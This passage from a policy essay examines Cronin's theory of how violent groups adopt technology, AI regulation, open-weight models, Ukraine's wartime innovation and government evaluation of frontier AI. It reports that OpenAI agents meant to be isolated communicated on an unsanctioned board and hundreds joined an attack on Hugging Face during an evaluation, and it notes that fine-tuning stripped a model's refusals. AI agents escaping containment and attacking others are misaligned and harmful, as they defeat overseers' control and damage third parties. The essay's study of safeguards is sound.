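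Cronin replies that governing the internet would be the subject of a different book. Many of the devices she studies don't depend on the web; a small drone, for example, can fly by radio. She lists several international and nonprofit initiatives on robotics and AI, and says she never claimed that only states govern technology. Her book describes abuses by governments, including the American raids on immigrants in 1919. In her closing paragraph she calls for a "middle way" between the repression of authoritarian states and the American habit of dismissing the danger from individuals and small groups.

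This deals with the charge that she trusts states too much, but a legislator can't use it to write a rule, because almost any democratic regulation falls somewhere between repression and doing nothing. The Cyber Resilience Act is a better answer to Avant than Cronin's, since it adjusts duties to risk and leaves technical details to European standards bodies that include industry. This is a form of the shared governance Avant recommends, but it also gives companies a chance to weaken the standards they will have to meet.

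### Safeguards on AI models

Cronin addressed AI regulation directly but briefly in her 2023 article, describing Chinese rules that prohibited discrimination by AI, held companies liable for any harm and required security assessments before release. She wrote that similar measures would also benefit citizens of democracies, but she did not endorse the accompanying censorship. She also accused American developers of competing "heedless of the dangers to the public".

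Cronin doesn't appear to have published a more detailed proposal since. Regan (2026), in *Critical Crossroads*, describes three series of talks on technology and security that she moderated during the 2025–26 academic year, but mentions no regulatory plan of hers. Applying her ideas to the events of 2026 therefore means going beyond what she has written.

A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control after release than the makers of most products. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate filters, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse it. Attackers look for wording that gets past the filters, but the company can study those attempts and respond.

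Some developers have accepted high costs to prevent misuse. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic gives up sales in the meantime, and its law-abiding customers have to wait. Cronin asked for this kind of restraint in 2020, but it is voluntary, like DJI's no-fly zones, and Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough. In an interview with Chen and LaMattina in *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting access to advanced models won't stop bad actors while China's open models keep improving.

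Courts may provide a stronger incentive. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026), *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

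If California wins, developers will have a financial reason to spend more on containment, which is roughly how liability is supposed to work. The case is an imperfect test of Cronin's argument because OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no outsider had used its product for violence. It is harder to decide whether a developer should pay for a crime that a customer commits with its model, because the customer chose to commit it.

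Open-weight models are an even harder case. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot see how that person uses them, close an account or force an update. The filters on the developer's servers no longer apply, and further training can remove any refusals built into the model. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

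Designers can still build in some protection before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models then resisted substantial efforts to teach them the missing knowledge, although they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. This is security by design in a fairly strict sense, since the protection doesn't depend on the developer's continued control. But filtering is much easier to apply to specialised knowledge than to a general skill such as programming, which attackers and defenders both need.

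Most of a developer's responsibility for open weights falls before publication, so Cronin's support for pre-release assessments is more relevant here than her support for liability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends "selective openness", partly so that choices made now don't rule out safe openness when models are more capable and harder to govern. An assessment could support that approach if the government had the power to delay the release of a model that failed. Liability would give a large American company a reason to take the assessment seriously, but it would do little to deter a foreign laboratory with no assets in the United States, and nothing to deter someone who uploads an altered copy anonymously.

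## Rebuilding government's ability to anticipate technological threats

A government can't judge a product before release unless it employs people who understand the product and have thought about how someone might misuse it. Cronin's 2020 article is mostly about finding such people and giving them the freedom to work. She wrote it for a military audience to help the United States avoid strategic surprise, which occurs when a development that a government failed to foresee undermines its security plans.

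### Cronin's programme for reform

Cronin writes that the US military "cannot innovate their way out of an open technological revolution". She wants the armed forces to accept that commerce, rather than their own laboratories, now drives the technology they will face. She argues that strategists should plan around the whole of society, because a destabilising surprise may come from a small group or a company as easily as from a rival state. She also wants the government to train and reward people who can work in both the military and the technology industry.

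Some of her evidence comes from the Second World War, when knowing how to use a technology often mattered more than having the best version. Germany began the war with more advanced radar than Britain, but parts of the Luftwaffe resisted it. The British built radar into every part of their air defences. American submarine commanders had trained in peacetime to stay hidden and rely on sonar, which was little use against fast convoys of merchant ships. Many kept to their training anyway, and the Navy relieved 30 percent of the commanders in 1942.

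These cases show that an organisation can own a technology and still use it badly. They are weaker evidence about forecasting, because none of them required anyone to predict what civilians would do with a product.

Cronin thinks the Pentagon drew on the wrong history when it adopted the Third Offset Strategy, a plan from the 2010s to develop military robots and teams of humans and machines. During the Cold War, the United States offset the Soviet Union's larger forces with technology it controlled. Rivals and violent groups can also use today's commercial technology.

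Cronin's whole-of-society approach includes the public. According to Stiles, Cronin's book recommends teaching people to judge what they read online, so that violent groups have fewer vulnerable citizens to target.

### Persuading companies instead of commanding them

Cronin rejects coercing companies to serve military aims, which she calls "inherently impossible, as well as undesirable". "Undesirable" is easier to defend than "impossible", since Russia and China manage it and American law already lets the president put defence orders ahead of a firm's other customers. But an order can't make a talented engineer stay at the firm or have a good idea. Nobel, Marconi and the Wright brothers wanted to invent independently, and Cronin thinks today's inventors are similar.

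Cronin also thinks it is too late for government to lead digital research again on a large scale. For decades, scientists joined the armed services and government-funded institutes such as RAND because the most advanced work was there, as physicists had joined the Manhattan Project. Companies now attract scientists for the same reason. This is an argument against government trying to run the leading laboratory, but not against it funding research, since public money produced much of the technology that she says the government opened to commerce in 1993.

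She would rather appeal to engineers' ideals and have the government take on some of their economic risk. The obstacles she names are mostly bureaucratic. The military promotes officers along a fixed career path, and she wants people with unusual backgrounds to be able to move in and out of service without penalty. Her example is Army Futures Command, which the US Army created in 2018 to modernise its forces. She argues that it won't recognise the most promising commercial technologies if it employs only career officers and civil servants who have never worked at a start-up or taken a business risk.

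Procurement also deters companies. Government contracts are slow, risky and expensive to win, and the system favours established contractors who know how it works. Cronin writes that most start-ups can't survive the process, and that inventors can sell a new idea faster in commercial markets.

Cronin doubts that culture is the main problem, even though Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the Pentagon. She cites a survey in which 53 percent of Americans under 29 had great confidence in the military. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because it covered young people in general and measured their trust in the military, not their willingness to build weapons software.

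Easier movement between government and industry also creates a conflict of interest that she leaves out. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to treat it leniently. Waiting periods and disclosure rules can reduce that risk, but they make the moves less attractive.

### Ukraine's use of commercial technology

Cronin's fullest example of a state drawing on private and open-source innovation is Ukraine. In her 2023 article, she describes how Ukrainians combined ordinary products into a system for finding and hitting Russian forces. In the first month of the invasion, 260,000 people used a government app, Diia, to report what Russian troops were doing. Commercial satellites and hobby drones supplied images, and a program called Delta put the information on a shared map. Molfar, an open-source intelligence company, took two and a half hours to locate a Russian brigade's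 base from journalists' pictures, and Ukraine struck the base a month later.

In April 2023 Ukraine's government launched Brave1, a portal that connects inventors and companies with the military. Cronin wanted Western governments to direct more money and attention to it, instead of expecting Ukrainian conscripts to master Western tactics quickly.

She also says that Ukrainians were well prepared before the war to use accessible technology. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) likewise say in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, that outsiders overlooked the preparations Ukraine had made since Russia's first invasion in 2014. This is a fair description of the country's programmers and volunteers, but much less so of its defence ministry.

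CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* reports that Ukraine's defence sector was "almost entirely isolated from the innovations of the commercial sector" before 2022. The sector met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment between 2014 and 2020. Prototypes took between three and twenty years to develop, and corruption was common. After the invasion, private companies cut development time to between a few weeks and six months, and the government let units buy equipment directly and use new systems after a much shorter approval process.

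Ukraine's experience supports Cronin's view of what a reformed system can do, but it is a poor example of reforming before a crisis. The government changed its rules when the country's survival was at stake, and officials expect the full approval process to return after the war. In peacetime, a failed purchase is a bigger risk for a ministry than a slow one.

Cronin calls this innovation a key reason for Ukraine's survival. That is plausible, but the innovation's effect is hard to separate from that of the artillery, air defences and other military aid that arrived at the same time. She overstates at least one example when she writes that Ukrainian forces destroyed a 40-mile Russian column that satellites had spotted on its way to Kyiv. The column stalled with supply problems, and much of it dispersed and later withdrew.

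By June 2026, decentralised innovation in Ukraine had become institutionalised, partly through Brave1, according to ISDP (2026), a Stockholm policy institute. The methods have also spread. The Carnegie Endowment finds similar practices in Myanmar, where the Karenni Nationalities Defense Force is fighting the military junta. Cronin had warned that criminals and authoritarian governments would also learn from Ukraine.

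### Testing the list of traits on a drone and two AI models

Cronin intends her theory of lethal empowerment to help predict which technologies violent groups will adopt. She hasn't published a scoring of AI models against her list of traits, but an analyst could do it roughly like this:

| Trait | Hobby drone | Open-weight model | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible, off the shelf | Sold in ordinary shops | Anyone can download it | Anyone can open an account, but the owner can close it |
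| Cheap | Hundreds of dollars | Free, though large models need costly hardware | Cheap for a question, expensive for long tasks |
| Simple to use | Yes | Yes, after some setup | Yes |
| Transportable, concealable | Easy to carry, but visible in flight | Fits on a disk and can run offline | Stays on the owner's servers, which can record its use |
| Effective | Proven in war | Depends on the task | Most capable, but with safeguards |
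| No longer cutting-edge | Yes | Some months behind the best | No |
| Multiuse, open to unexpected uses | Yes | Yes, and users can alter it | Yes, within the owner's limits |
| Part of a cluster | Phones, cameras, 3D printers | Other software, drones | Other software, drones |
| Symbolically resonant | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly |

The drone fits best, but this gives the list only a little support because Cronin had already seen the Islamic State use drones when she published it. Both AI models do badly on symbolism because they have no shape to put on a flag. Even a smartphone makes a poor symbol, as Spindel observes in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, because a terrorist holding one up looks like billions of other people.

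The closed model differs from the open one mainly in being cutting-edge and in letting its owner monitor and exclude users. Neither protection lasts for a given capability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

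The rate varies considerably around the average. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the annual fall was 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Benchmark questions are also much more clearly defined than the task of planning an attack, and cheaper AI doesn't make it easier to get explosives or a safe place to work.

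The owner of a cheap model can still control it unless open copies exist. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Forecasters should therefore apply Cronin's list to capabilities instead of products. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, officials should plan for a violent group to be able to do it privately in about a year. This adds a date to the list, which otherwise only identifies candidates.

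### What violent groups have done with AI

Spindel reports that Cronin's book predicted violent groups would use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but were unlikely to obtain or adopt full AI. That prediction can now be checked. On Cronin's scale, as Stiles explains it, a semi-autonomous weapon proposes an action that a person must approve, while a supervised one acts unless a person intervenes. Cronin equated full autonomy with AI and wrote that it did not yet exist.

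The expectation about autonomous systems looks reasonable. Langan Riekhof and Lin point to the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that disrupted Red Sea shipping with complex multi-drone attacks. They are an imperfect example because they govern territory and have Iranian support, but software may soon help weaker groups as well. Ukrainian personnel told CSIS that AI navigation and targeting had raised the success rate of strikes by cheap drones from about 20 percent to as much as 70 percent, partly by compensating for unskilled operators.

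The expectation about AI has proved less accurate. A machine that can fight entirely on its own is still hard for a small group to get, but "full AI" also covered capable general-purpose models, which anyone can now rent or download.

Known uses of AI by attackers and extremists have been fairly ordinary. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had also consulted an AI chat program. Supporters of the Islamic State have made propaganda newscasts with AI-generated presenters. AI may have saved these people time, but none of these cases proves that it let them do something they couldn't have done without it.

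The public record probably undercounts the use of open models. Investigators can ask a company for a suspect's conversations with its chatbot, but a model running on the suspect's own computer leaves no records with anyone else.

### Useful technologies and abusive states

Avant's objection that useful technologies have the same traits is a serious problem for a forecaster. Suppose that 1,000 new consumer technologies reach the market and violent groups adopt five of them. If a forecaster using the list flags all five along with 295 harmless ones, fewer than 2 percent of the warnings are correct.

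Such a list can still be worth using if false alarms do little harm. A government can afford to have an analyst follow 300 products, even though restricting all of them would be absurd. Before doing more than monitoring a product, officials would need other evidence, such as signs that a violent group is experimenting with it.

Avant argues that states misuse technology too. Her examples are targeted killings by drone, leaders who spread falsehoods on social media, and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. Cronin replies that the book's main question is how non-state groups innovate.

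That is a fair defence of the book's scope, but the objection applies more strongly to her reforms. Cronin wants the military to pay closer attention to open technologies, "especially who is using them", but most of those users are law-abiding hobbyists. Ukraine used facial recognition and an app for reporting what people saw, and a government could use both against its own citizens. A forecasting office would be safer if it studied products, prices and published research, and left the investigation of individuals to police who need a legal reason to begin.

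### Hoover's framework for technological surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin offer a more practical guide to forecasting than Cronin does. They count a technological surprise as strategic if it overturns core planning assumptions, changes an important field and forces a major response. Such a surprise can come from a scientific breakthrough, its timing, a new use, rapid adoption, long-delayed side effects, or several technologies acting together. Cronin's list mostly concerns new uses and rapid adoption. It would not have helped anyone foresee the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, which arrived at least five years earlier than American intelligence expected.

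Langan Riekhof and Lin's main AI example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that shocked American policymakers in January 2025. Most AI researchers were not surprised, because papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the policymakers' surprise on officials' lack of regular contact with researchers and on the assumption that China could not make up for weaker chips with better software. The example supports Cronin's case for bringing people from industry into government.

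They recommend that teams of scientists try to build what a competitor might build, that an official devil's advocate argue that unlikely events could happen, and that agencies rehearse their responses. After a surprise, they also want reviewers to examine why leaders ignored warnings, as well as why analysts failed to give them. Cronin agrees that surprise is inevitable and that planners must allow for it, but she proposes no comparable procedures.

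They partly acknowledge a problem with their definition. If a surprise is strategic only when it calls for a major response, officials have some say in what counts, and it is hard to measure how often the forecasters were right.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Tracking DeepSeek by watching public sources works because its researchers published so much. Open innovation is easy to observe even though it is hard to control. Government testers can download an open-weight model and examine it without the developer's permission, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025.

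The American centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, how well it works without supervision, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. For a closed model, the results depend on what the company provides. A tester using the public version may not be able to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is only refusing to use it. Testers need a version without safeguards to find out, and they need it before release if they are to give warning by then. Both bodies have relied on voluntary agreements for this access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with the American body in August 2024.

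Testing a finished model also doesn't show how soon a better one will follow. METR studied this at Anthropic with unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

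That range is wide for a forecaster. Progress that took two years at the old pace would take about 18 months at the low end and eight months at the high end. More access might not have narrowed the range much, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

Outsiders know even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and Cronin's account of diffusion supports it, but the redactions leave readers to take the conclusion largely on trust.

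An earlier Anthropic report shows why the missing detail matters. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

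METR could read the redacted material but could not publish it. A government body with security-cleared staff could examine the same evidence and keep it secret, if it had a legal right to request it. It would also need enough staff who could understand the evidence. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study one question at one company.
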